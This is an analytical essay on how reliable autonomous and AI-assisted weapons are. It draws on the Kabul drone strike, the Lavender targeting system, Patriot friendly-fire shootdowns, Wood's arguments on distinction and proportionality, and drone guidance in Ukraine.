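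One strike, on 29 August 2021 during the US evacuation of Kabul, is much better documented. A strike cell in Qatar, assigned to disrupt attacks on the evacuation, wrongly identified an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as a threat and followed him as he drove around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The Intercept (2021) reports that aerial surveillance lasted eight hours. A drone then fired on him in a residential compound, killing three men and seven children. CIVIC, a group that campaigns for the protection of civilians in war, lists Ahmadi and three of his children among the dead, and the youngest victim was two.

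Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the Kabul drone strike and found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", but no violation of the law of war, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that his team reviewed the strike cell's communications and the same data and intelligence the cell had seen, and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Said acknowledged that he had weeks to review material that the strike cell had to digest in hours.

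Confirmation bias explains why eight hours of watching could make matters worse. Suppose the odds of a given car carrying a bomb are 1 to 1,000, and its driver stops at a house or loads a bag. Aid workers and bombers both do these things, so the odds should barely change. But analysts who already expect a bomber may treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker. After ten acts they have doubled the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1,000, and an ordinary driver now looks more likely than not to be a bomber. If none of the acts distinguishes the two kinds of driver, watching longer only gives the analysts more chances to make the same mistake.

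The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and only called it a "tragic mistake" on 17 September, 19 days after the strike (Michigan Public, *Pentagon Reverses Itself*, 2021). An official tallying the results of drone strikes in early September could have counted this one as a success. Most strikes get far less scrutiny, so tallies of their results are probably even less reliable.

### Is the machine or the task at fault?

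The Kabul strike is good evidence that identifying targets by their behaviour is hard. The people watching Ahmadi, an aid worker, had hours of video, other intelligence and colleagues to consult, and they still mistook him for a bomber. A small armed drone would have less information and help. People can make this kind of error without software, which critics who blame software for the errors in Gaza need to explain.

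One officer who had used Lavender thought it more reliable than a soldier. "We all lost people on October 7", he said in a passage that Ynet quotes, and the machine "operates objectively". He was partly right, since software doesn't grieve and will give two men with the same phone records the same score. But people chose the examples it learned from, including the civil defence workers, and the cut-off, and their anger could affect where they set it.

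These cases don't show whether machines or people make more mistakes. Kabul is a single strike, and the public knows about it in such detail because it went wrong. The 90% for Lavender comes from anonymous officers' accounts of their own army's check. A fair comparison would give analysts and software the same records on a few hundred people whose real status was later confirmed, and count each side's errors. It would also have to use the same kind of place, since the figures from Pakistan and Gaza differ so much merely because militants were rarer in one than in the other.

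Machines increase the number of judgements an army can make. To watch each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list for eight hours, as the strike cell watched Ahmadi, one team would need 296,000 hours, or nearly 150 years of full-time work. An army that relies on human watching has to limit whom it watches, and will probably choose the people it has most reason to suspect. With software it can judge everyone, including the many thousands about whom it knows little. Even if the software is somewhat more accurate than the analysts, its errors could lead to thousands of wrongful strikes, where the analysts' errors would lead to a handful.

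The inspector general's review also contains a detail that favours machines. Video taken two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, CBS News reports. Object-recognition software monitoring the footage might have raised an alarm. It might also have missed the child, because the detectors that European researchers tested on military footage did poorly on small objects seen from the air. Better software could plausibly spot people in such footage, but interpreting Ahmadi's stops required knowing who he was and what he was working on.

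The evidence from Pakistan and Gaza applies only partly to autonomous weapons. Both programs used long phone records covering whole populations, while a drone assessing a stranger using its own camera would have a few minutes of video. Its errors could be different. A borrowed phone wouldn't cause it to misidentify a man as his brother, but it would also have no record that he had spent the previous month teaching at a school.

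How much difference human approval makes is also uncertain. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, reviewers let almost every name through, so an autonomous system with the same list would have produced fairly similar results in Gaza. If the IDF's account is right, analysts did much of the sorting themselves, and the strikes are weaker evidence about the software. In September 2026 the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

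## When is a robot as safe as a munition with no intelligence?

A robot that often mistakes civilians for soldiers can still be as safe as shelling if it stays within an area that an army could lawfully have shelled, and for no longer than the shelling would have lasted. The shelling would kill whoever was there, so a robot that kills only some of them does no worse. If the robot searches a wider area or stays longer, it could do worse than the shelling, depending on how many civilians it meets and how often it attacks them by mistake.

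For some missions, the realistic alternative to a robot is an artillery shell or a bomb, which senses nothing about what it hits. Critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them instead with a careful soldier who can look at a person before firing.

### The trench and the headquarters

In a footnote to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood imagines an army sending a fully autonomous robot to clear an enemy trench that only soldiers use. The army limits the robot to the trench and to a short period. His argument goes roughly like this:

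1. An army may shell such a trench without checking who is in it.
2. A robot that stays in the trench for the same short time can harm only people whom the shells could have harmed.
3. The robot therefore adds no danger, and if the shelling is permissible, so is sending the robot without supervision.

Even a robot whose software was so poor that it shot everyone it met in the trench would kill no more people than a barrage that killed everyone there, as long as the robot stayed in the trench. But someone has to establish beforehand that only soldiers use the trench, just as they would before shelling it.

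Wood claims only that this "arguably" holds, and his caution seems right. He says gunners make no further judgements while they fire, which is true of a short salvo but not of a long bombardment. Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. An observer who sees villagers in the trench, or a white flag, can stop the guns before the next salvo, but nobody can stop an unsupervised robot. The robot should therefore be compared only with the shells that land before anyone could intervene, which may be just a minute's worth.

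Wood's other example, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, is an enemy command centre in a city, next to an office building where a few dozen people work during the day. Most of the people inside the command centre are soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians too, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood supposes, for illustration, that destroying the command centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths.

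The attacker has two weapons. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre, with a small risk to the office workers next door. A small quadcopter with a gun would shoot the people its software identifies as soldiers. The software recognises combat dress very reliably but is only moderately good at recognising weapons, so Wood expects the quadcopter to kill every soldier and three to five civilians holding things like mops or telephones.

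Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, so Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and that using the bomb instead would be illegal, unless perhaps the army needed to keep the drone intact for another mission.

This drone is very inaccurate. If seven or eight civilians are inside and it kills four, it attacks about half the civilians it encounters. If it got into the office building and attacked the 36 people there at the same rate, it would kill about 19 more and exceed Wood's limit of 20. It is safer than the bomb only because it stays in a building whose occupants the bomb would have killed anyway. Still, no civilian in the building is worse off with the drone than with the bomb, which makes the argument hard to reject.

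Wood's choice of alternatives is easier to question. Article 57 covers all feasible means of attack, and the bomb may not be the only alternative to the autonomous quadcopter. If a pilot could fly the same quadcopter by video link and kill one civilian instead of four, using the pilot would be legally preferable. Wood's argument is therefore strongest where jamming or distance rules out human control.

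### How large an area can the robot search?

A robot is often useful because its user doesn't know exactly where the enemy is. In that case, it has to search more ground than a shell would destroy. Heller's example is Russia's Lancet drones, which circle a predetermined area and then attack a preselected target without human intervention. A simple condition determines how much ground a weapon can search before it becomes more dangerous than a shell.

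Suppose there are d civilians per square kilometre everywhere, and a shell kills everyone within an area B. On average it kills d × B civilians. A robot that searches an area A meets d × A civilians. If it attacks each of them with probability f, and each mistaken attack harms one person, it harms f × d × A civilians. The density d appears in both totals and cancels out, so the robot is no worse than the shell when

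f × A ≤ B

A hypothetical shell kills everyone within about 40 metres, an area of 0.005 km². If the robot attacks 1% of the civilians it meets (f = 1%), it can search 0.5 km², a hundred times the blast area, and still be as safe as the shell. If unfamiliar conditions raise f to 10%, it can search only 0.05 km². The last column of the table assumes 1,000 civilians per square kilometre, so the shell would kill five.

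| Chance of attacking a civilian it meets (f) | Largest area it can search | Side of a square that size | Civilians harmed if it searches 0.5 km² anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 km² | 2.2 km | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 km² | 710 m | 5 |
| 10% | 0.05 km² | 220 m | 50 |
| 50% | 0.01 km² | 100 m | 250 |
| 100% | 0.005 km² | 71 m | 500 |

The bottom row is the trench, where even a robot that shoots everyone is no worse than the shell because the robot searches only the blast area. In every other row, the army has to know f and can only estimate it from tests, which may not cover the conditions the robot will meet. If the army believes f is 1% when it is really 10%, the robot will harm 50 civilians instead of the expected five.

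Such mistakes may be most likely where armies most want autonomy. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper calling for a legal minimum of human involvement, argues that the fragility of current AI models is most dangerous in the situations that make autonomy necessary, such as operating without communications.

The condition rests on several assumptions:

- Civilians are equally dense in the blast area and the search area.
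- The shell kills everyone in its blast area.
- Each mistaken attack harms one person, and the robot has enough ammunition to make them all.
- The robot meets each civilian once, f stays the same throughout, and the robot never leaves its area.
- The shell and the robot would achieve the same military result.
- The army could lawfully have fired the shell.

Equal density is probably the least realistic of these assumptions, because a careful commander aims shells away from civilians. Suppose a shell would land in an empty field, while the robot's search area includes a village of 300 people. With f at 1%, the robot harms about three people and the shell harms none, even if the areas satisfy the condition. A commander who knows where people are should therefore count civilians instead of square kilometres, and check that f times the number the robot will meet does not exceed the number in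 the blast area.

The other assumptions are easier to adjust. If each mistaken attack harms three people, the permitted search area shrinks to a third. A weapon that carries a single small charge can make only one mistaken attack, which limits the harm however far it flies.

Such a weapon also wastes itself if it attacks the wrong thing, so armies have their own reason to limit the search. The engineer Jacques modelled a munition looking for one target, placed at random in an area among randomly scattered false targets, meaning anything that could fool its recognition software. Let x be the number of false targets that the munition would attack if it had enough charges to search the whole area. If it has one charge and always recognises the real target, its chance of reaching that target before attacking something else is

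(1 − e⁻ˣ) / x

In the example with 1,000 civilians per square kilometre and f at 1%, searching 0.5 km² gives x = 5, so the munition reaches its target about 20% of the time. Searching 0.05 km² gives x = 0.5, and the munition reaches its target about 79% of the time.

Engineers can also reduce f by raising the software's match threshold. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007), a US Air Force thesis, works out how to vary this threshold during a search to maximise the chance of attacking the target while capping the chance of attacking a false one. The method uses an estimate from battlefield intelligence of how many false targets the area contains. If those false targets are refugees on the move, the estimate may soon be out of date.

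### A missile that predictably hits the wrong thing

A single average value of f is nearly meaningless for some weapons, such as the radar-homing or anti-radiation missile. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* explains that this missile locks on to the strongest radio source in its sensor's cone of view, whether civilian or military.

If the enemy's radar is the only transmitter in the cone, the missile will almost never select anything else. It could fly past ten thousand civilians without homing in on any of them, because they don't emit anything it responds to. But if a civilian radar station in the cone has a stronger signal than the enemy's, the missile will nearly always select that instead. In that case the missile is more dangerous than an unguided shell, even though it is more capable, because a shell aimed at the enemy's radar would have landed somewhere near it.

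The missile works the same way in both places, and a competent user can foresee both results. Wood therefore blames the user. That seems fair if the civilian transmitter was there at launch and the user could have known about it. But suppose the enemy's crew switch off their radar after the launch. A weaker civilian transmitter that posed no problem at launch may now be the strongest source. The missile is as predictable as before, but to foresee this result the user would also have had to predict the enemy's behaviour.

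### What can change after launch

A gunner knows roughly where a shell will land and can study that spot, or hold fire until a bus has passed. The gunner would have to study a hundred times as much ground to know as much about a robot's search area of 0.5 km².

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, replies that no weapon gives its user full control over the outcome. Wind moves bullets, grenade fragments scatter unpredictably, and the situation can change even while a bullet is in flight. Users control a weapon by setting limits beforehand, such as where it goes, when it switches itself off, which sensors it uses and how much explosive it carries. He accepts that these precautions must grow with the distance and delay between launch and strike. He also rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, since their behaviour could change after launch.

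Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to find its targets. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. An army can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. Both precautions reduce the number of machines it could mistake for tanks, without improving the software. Wood also suggests making the weapon attack only when several sensors agree. That should help with objects that fool only one sensor, but a bulldozer is loud, heavy and made of metal, so it may fool all three. A camera might help more, at least in clear weather.

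These replies are persuasive for a short mission in a place the army has watched. Wood is right that a grenade and a searching robot both involve uncertainty about who will be hit, but the amount of uncertainty also matters. A grenade mainly endangers people within a few dozen metres, though some fragments fly much further, while the robot may strike anywhere in its search area.

The duration of an attack affects its harm much as the area does. Suppose one civilian walks into a trench every ten minutes, and a one-minute salvo would kill anyone who entered during that minute. The salvo then kills 0.1 civilians on average. A robot that attacks 10% of the civilians it meets kills as many in ten minutes. If it stays for an hour, it meets six civilians on average and kills 0.6, six times as many as the salvo. If it stays for only one minute, it kills a tenth as many as the salvo, because it may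 spare a civilian who walks in unexpectedly, whom the shells would kill.

### Why landmines are a counterexample

A weapon with no intelligence can still be unacceptable. An anti-personnel landmine senses little more than pressure, and the soldiers who lay it know exactly where it is, yet most states have joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans these mines.

A mine may cover less ground than a doormat, but it can stay active for decades. Suppose that ten villagers a day walk a path with a mine under it, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of stepping on it per walk. Over a week, the chance that it kills or injures one of them is about 0.7%. Over 20 years, or 73,000 walks, the chance is above 99.9%. A shell that explodes on landing doesn't pose this lasting risk, though one that fails to explode may.

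In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025) assesses autonomous weapons using historical precedents, including landmines. He finds that such technologies repeatedly weaken human control, make it hard to distinguish civilians from combatants, and complicate accountability. The United States never ratified the treaty. According to a footnote by Scholz and Galliott in *AI in Weapons*, it chose instead to stop using mines that can't destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. In the example, a mine that stopped working after a week would have left the villagers with only the 0.7% risk.

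The ban also doesn't cover anti-tank mines, which usually need a vehicle's weight to set them off. Wood considers these mines clearly acceptable if soldiers take proper precautions, and notes that Frank Sauer, a critic of autonomous weapons, has begun to discuss "ethical mines". So mines can be consistent with the trench argument if they respond to the right kind of target and stop working soon enough.

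But the treaty bans anti-personnel mines even for an army that would mark and clear them carefully. Wood assumes that the users of autonomous weapons act in good faith, since he thinks rules would make no difference to those who don't. The history of mines suggests a third group, users who mean no harm to civilians but leave a weapon active because removing it is dangerous or expensive. Wood's comparison can show that a particular mission is acceptable, but whether states should permit a type of weapon also depends on how often people will use it outside such missions.

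### When every robot makes the same mistake

Robots with identical software tend to make the same mistakes in the same conditions. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security explored this danger in the center's 2016 *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, he warns that a faulty weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that many weapons of the same type could fail at the same time. They might also attack their own side.

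The search-area condition compares averages, so it can hide this danger. Suppose an army fires 100 shells a day for ten days, each with the 0.005 km² blast area, in a region with 100 civilians per square kilometre. The shells kill about 50 civilians a day, or 500 in total. Now suppose it sends 100 robots a day instead, each searching 0.5 km². On nine days f is only 0.1%, and the robots kill about five civilians a day. On the tenth day fog raises f to 9.1%, and they kill about 455. The total is again 500, and the average f is exactly the 1% that the condition allows.

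After nine days, the army would have good reason to think that its robots were ten times safer than shells. It might well let them search ten times as much ground, as the condition seems to permit. If it did, the robots would kill about 4,550 people on the next foggy day.

Shells can fail together too, for instance if an officer gives a whole battery the wrong coordinates. But an observer can correct the aim after the first salvo. With unsupervised robots, the army may not learn about the error until the mission is over.

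Having several weapons check the same object could reduce mistakes. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, another US Air Force thesis, found that classifying objects cooperatively significantly reduced attacks on false targets. How much this helps depends on whether the weapons err independently. If each of two munitions mistakes 10% of civilians for targets, and both must agree before either attacks, independent errors would cut the rate to 1%. If they run the same software and view the object through the same fog, the rate could stay close to 10%. Different viewing angles or different kinds of sensor should help more than extra copies of one weapon.

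### Is a mistaken attack worse than an incidental death?

Some people would object to the headquarters drone even though it kills fewer civilians than a bomb. A bomb kills a cleaner because she is near a military target, but the drone aims at the cleaner herself. Since the law forbids directing attacks at civilians, the drone might violate the principle of distinction even if the bomb does not.

Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the commander didn't break the law by launching the drone, because the commander directed it at a military objective, the command centre, with the same intention as when dropping the bomb. If the drone's poor ability to tell soldiers from civilians made the launch unlawful, dropping the bomb would be worse, since the bomb can't tell them apart at all.

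Wood also argues that no one breaks the law when the drone fires at the cleaner. The commander does nothing new at that moment, and the drone isn't an agent. Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and Wood holds that only people can act, while machines execute processes. He therefore considers the cleaner's death incidental to the commander's attack on the building, and the rule of proportionality determines whether it was acceptable.

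Wood acknowledges that some scholars, and on his account the International Criminal Court, would say the bomb also breaches distinction, because the attacker can't destroy the building without killing the civilians inside. He rejects this view because it would prohibit attacks on any target where an enemy had put hostages.

His reply works fairly well for the headquarters, since the whole building is a military objective. It works less well for an example in his 2026 article, where a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square, because a map square isn't a military objective. Article 51 even forbids attackers to bombard several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. If the weapon strikes a bulldozer two kilometres from the nearest tank, it's hard to say what the driver's death was incidental to.

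Wood could answer that an "attack" can be a large combined effort, a reading he takes from the ICRC's commentary on the protocol. But if a single attack could cover an unlimited area, every mistaken strike within it would count as incidental, and distinction would no longer protect anyone from a badly designed weapon. He therefore seems to need a limit on how far the weapon may search, justified by something other than the number of deaths.

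### A short list of things never to attack

An army can also keep its existing munitions and add a little intelligence to them. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People would choose the target, as they do now, but the weapon would carry a short, fixed list of things never to attack and would abort the strike if it unexpectedly detected one. The list would cover protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals and religious sites, and signals of surrender, including radio beacons. It would also cover people who are out of the fight, where the software can recognise them.

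They think Arkin's more ambitious design creates more opportunities for fatal errors because it relies on complex reasoning about matters such as proportionality, whereas their weapon only has to recognise a few things and stop.

The list can only prevent attacks, so with two exceptions it makes a missile safer or leaves it as dangerous as before. If the software misses a red cross on a hospital roof, the missile does what it would have done without the software. As in the trench, poor software adds no danger in such cases. The exceptions are that a missile that aborts in flight still has to come down somewhere, and that a false alarm may spare an enemy who then kills someone.

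Learned systems are also fairly well suited to recognizing the symbols. The law specifies what a red cross looks like, so developers can collect examples of it in most conditions.

An enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition stores, which Galliott and Scholz note is perfidy. Their weapon would respond only to symbols that the strike's planners didn't expect, so planners could still order an attack after establishing that a symbol is false. They could check suspicious symbols with the Red Cross. But if they wrongly dismiss a real hospital's symbol as fake, the weapon won't respond to it and the hospital won't be protected.

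An enemy could also try to hide a protected symbol from the software, so that the other side bombs a hospital. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, photographed it, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. A classifier read it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. Other researchers then showed that detectors, which have to find the sign in the scene themselves, recognised it correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz found it hard to imagine a pattern that would defeat a detector at every distance and angle and in all lighting, though they called for more research.

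An enemy may not need a pattern that fools a detector everywhere, though. Researchers with full access to a detector's model have designed physical patterns that fooled it under some conditions. Galliott and Scholz want to publish MinAI's code and data so that every country can afford MinAI and researchers can find its weaknesses, but publication would give an enemy the same access.

The list would also miss most civilians, who display no protected symbol. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. A train isn't a protected symbol or site, so someone would have to add trains to the list, and perhaps buses and ferries. In Wood's headquarters, the list would not protect a cleaner with a mop unless she had time to surrender and the drone recognised her surrender.

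## How have weapons with preset criteria performed in combat?

Weapons with preset criteria seem to have performed best in combat when people had made nearly all the decisions before the software took over. In Ukraine, software that steers a drone onto a target its pilot has already picked reportedly hits about three-quarters of the time. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air-defence system stopped every ballistic missile it engaged, but it also shot down two allied aircraft, partly because the US Army had prepared it for a different kind of war. For drones that choose their own targets, the public evidence consists of a few incidents, and nobody has published a hit rate.

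### The Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were meant to stop ballistic missiles aimed at coalition forces, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no orders to shoot at aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary.

The Patriot's computer therefore had to use preprogrammed criteria to distinguish missiles from everything else on its radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these covered an object's flight profile and other characteristics. The Cove, an Australian Army website, mentions speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to fit the many types available worldwide.

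Another criterion was whether an object replied to an identification signal. Military aircraft carry a transponder that replies automatically to coded radio signals from ground stations, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The coalition used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The software was more likely to classify an object as a missile if the object didn't reply.

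At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight profile met a Patriot system's preset criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen marked it as one coming straight at them. The crew challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both of the Tornado's crew.

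The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. There was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also had not loaded the Mode 1 IFF codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

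The board also blamed the classification criteria, which it thought should have been much tighter and tailored to the missiles Iraq was likely to use. It named the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and the crew's training among the other contributory factors. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

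US Central Command, which ran the war, did its own investigation. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

People decided to fire, so the Patriot wasn't acting as an autonomous weapon that night. But the crew had little information beyond the software's label and the lack of a transponder signal. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

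### The F/A-18

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar. Nobody died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two different accounts of how this happened.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, but had crews put their launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers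 to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

It is still unclear why the missile then hit the F/A-18. In a report for CNAS, Scharre suggests the jet may simply have been nearby when the missile switched on its own seeker.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a simpler account from Central Command. According to this official summary, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary didn't explain how the operators could have confused an aeroplane with a much faster missile.

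The accounts differ on whether the radars were tracking the jet and whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's account explains more, and he led the Army's later effort to keep Patriot crews alert, but he wrote it 14 years after the event. If interference produced the false track, it might also explain why two batteries agreed, since two radars affected by the same interference don't provide independent confirmation.

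An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### Were the written rules at fault?

Learned systems fail when conditions in the field differ from their training examples. The Patriot's record suggests that criteria written by programmers, who knew what the rules were, can fail for much the same reason.

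The Patriot did very well against ballistic missiles, the targets it was meant for. The Defense Science Board counted eight definite successes and one probable one in nine engagements, and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims all nine. Counting the two allied aircraft, however, 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly forces.

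That figure is consistent with a very low error rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries, which the board estimated gave the batteries millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft. If there were two million chances, two shootdowns amount to one error per million. Searching a town with face matching can likewise produce false matches even at a low error rate, because it involves so many comparisons.

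The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's operating philosophy, software and displays "a poor match" for the conditions in Iraq. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack, but there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile it engaged.

The reliability of the transponder rule depends on that ratio. If one friendly flight in 1,000 had a dead transponder, 41,000 flights would include 41 silent friendly aircraft, compared with nine enemy missiles, so a silent object would be more than four times as likely to be friendly. If the enemy had fired 500 missiles instead, a silent object would have been about 12 times as likely to be an enemy missile. The Patriot also checked flight profiles, which would have kept it from misclassifying many of the silent aircraft, but the same rule can still be sensible in one war and dangerous in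 another. A label shift can therefore undermine a written rule as well as a learned one.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard operated in about as restricted a domain as a weapon can have, and in a nuclear war its users would have tolerated a great deal of risk. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and harder to identify. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its automatic mode too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. The Army reversed its position after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud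 missiles, and Hawley's warnings in 1992 had no effect.

A rule that treats a missing transponder reply as a sign of hostility is only as reliable as the transponders. A working Mode 4 transponder would have saved the Tornado, which is a reason to blame the equipment rather than the rule. But the Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had already performed badly in many exercises, so planners could have foreseen this failure without knowing anything about the particular aircraft. The F/A-18 is weaker evidence against the criteria, at least on Hawley's account, which attributes its loss to a false radar track and an order with an unintended effect.

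A ban on firing at aircraft would have applied only after the Patriot's software had classified an object correctly, and the crews didn't think they were firing at aeroplanes. The physicist Theodore Postol came close to suggesting such a ban in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, where he rightly said that with Iraq's air force grounded there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane.

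Written criteria have the advantage that people can read them after an accident. The RAF board could compare the Tornado's descent with the rule and see that the rule was too broad. By December 2004 the Army said it had improved the software that classified objects in the air. With a learned system, investigators would have had to work out what the rule was before they could criticise it. However, a rule tightened to fit the missiles that planners expect may miss an unexpected one.

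### Last-mile guidance in Ukraine

Last-mile guidance leaves much less for the software to get wrong. Once the pilot has marked a vehicle on the drone's video, the software only has to track it and steer the drone into it. The pilot decides whether the vehicle is a lawful target, and does so seconds before the strike rather than hours or days earlier.

The best available data on hit rates for 2025 and 2026 come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that CSIS found drones hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time without the software and 70 to 80% of the time with it. The software helps because it doesn't need a steady radio link or a highly skilled pilot, both of which are often lacking at the front.

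CSIS found that units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits those hit rates fairly well. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, a unit would need 15 drones at a 15% hit rate, but only two at 75%.

Nobody seems to have measured success rates with and without guidance modules in a controlled way. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high rates. The units that got modules may also have had better pilots or easier targets than those that didn't. Still, the difference is so large that bias would have to be severe to explain it all. If the true rate with guidance were only 40%, it would still be at least double the rate without it.

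A hit here means the drone reached whatever the pilot marked. If he marked an ambulance by mistake, the software would reach it more reliably than he could by flying the drone manually. The software is more reliable because it replaces a bad radio link, so these hits are no evidence that software can judge targets.

Software in Ukraine has also become better at spotting targets. CSIS reported that it could recognise tanks, artillery, other vehicles and infantry at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at two kilometres in the best conditions. Those distances don't measure how often the software is wrong. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that found, selected and attacked targets entirely on its own. Even drones with some AI were rare at first. The armed forces bought 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's drone production.

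### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The fullest account is Andrew Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to this station. Once there, it was supposed to pick the exact object to strike by itself, but it hit a wall first. It was most likely meant to strike propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

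Three separate things went wrong, or could have, and software was responsible for only some of them.

People chose the petrol station as the target, so a human pilot with the same orders would have attacked it too. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, and nobody has publicly offered evidence that this one had become a military objective. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia chose petrol stations.

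It is unknown whether the recognition step worked. The drone may have recognised the tanks and flown straight at them with a building in the way, or it may not have found them yet. The Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that its developers had trained it in virtual reality, so it may have faced a distribution shift between simulated tanks and real ones. The drone never reached the tanks, so the incident doesn't show whether such a shift affected recognition.

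The drone exploded where it did because its navigation system couldn't get it round a building near the petrol station. Better navigation might not have saved anyone, because the drone would then have reached its target, a propane tank at the station. The deaths are therefore little evidence of how well software recognises targets, and stronger evidence about the judgement of the people who chose this one.

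Meduza's *NYT* (2026) presents evidence from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined wreckage that software controlled the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, and officials said the computer in this attack was unencrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain and the kinds of target in the code.

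The code is the best evidence that the drone chose its own target, but no outside expert has published an analysis of it. The other clues are weaker because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and a minicomputer with pictures of the terrain could be there only for navigation. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other drones were its products, but that doesn't show what the computers were doing. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three doesn't appear in the Times article.

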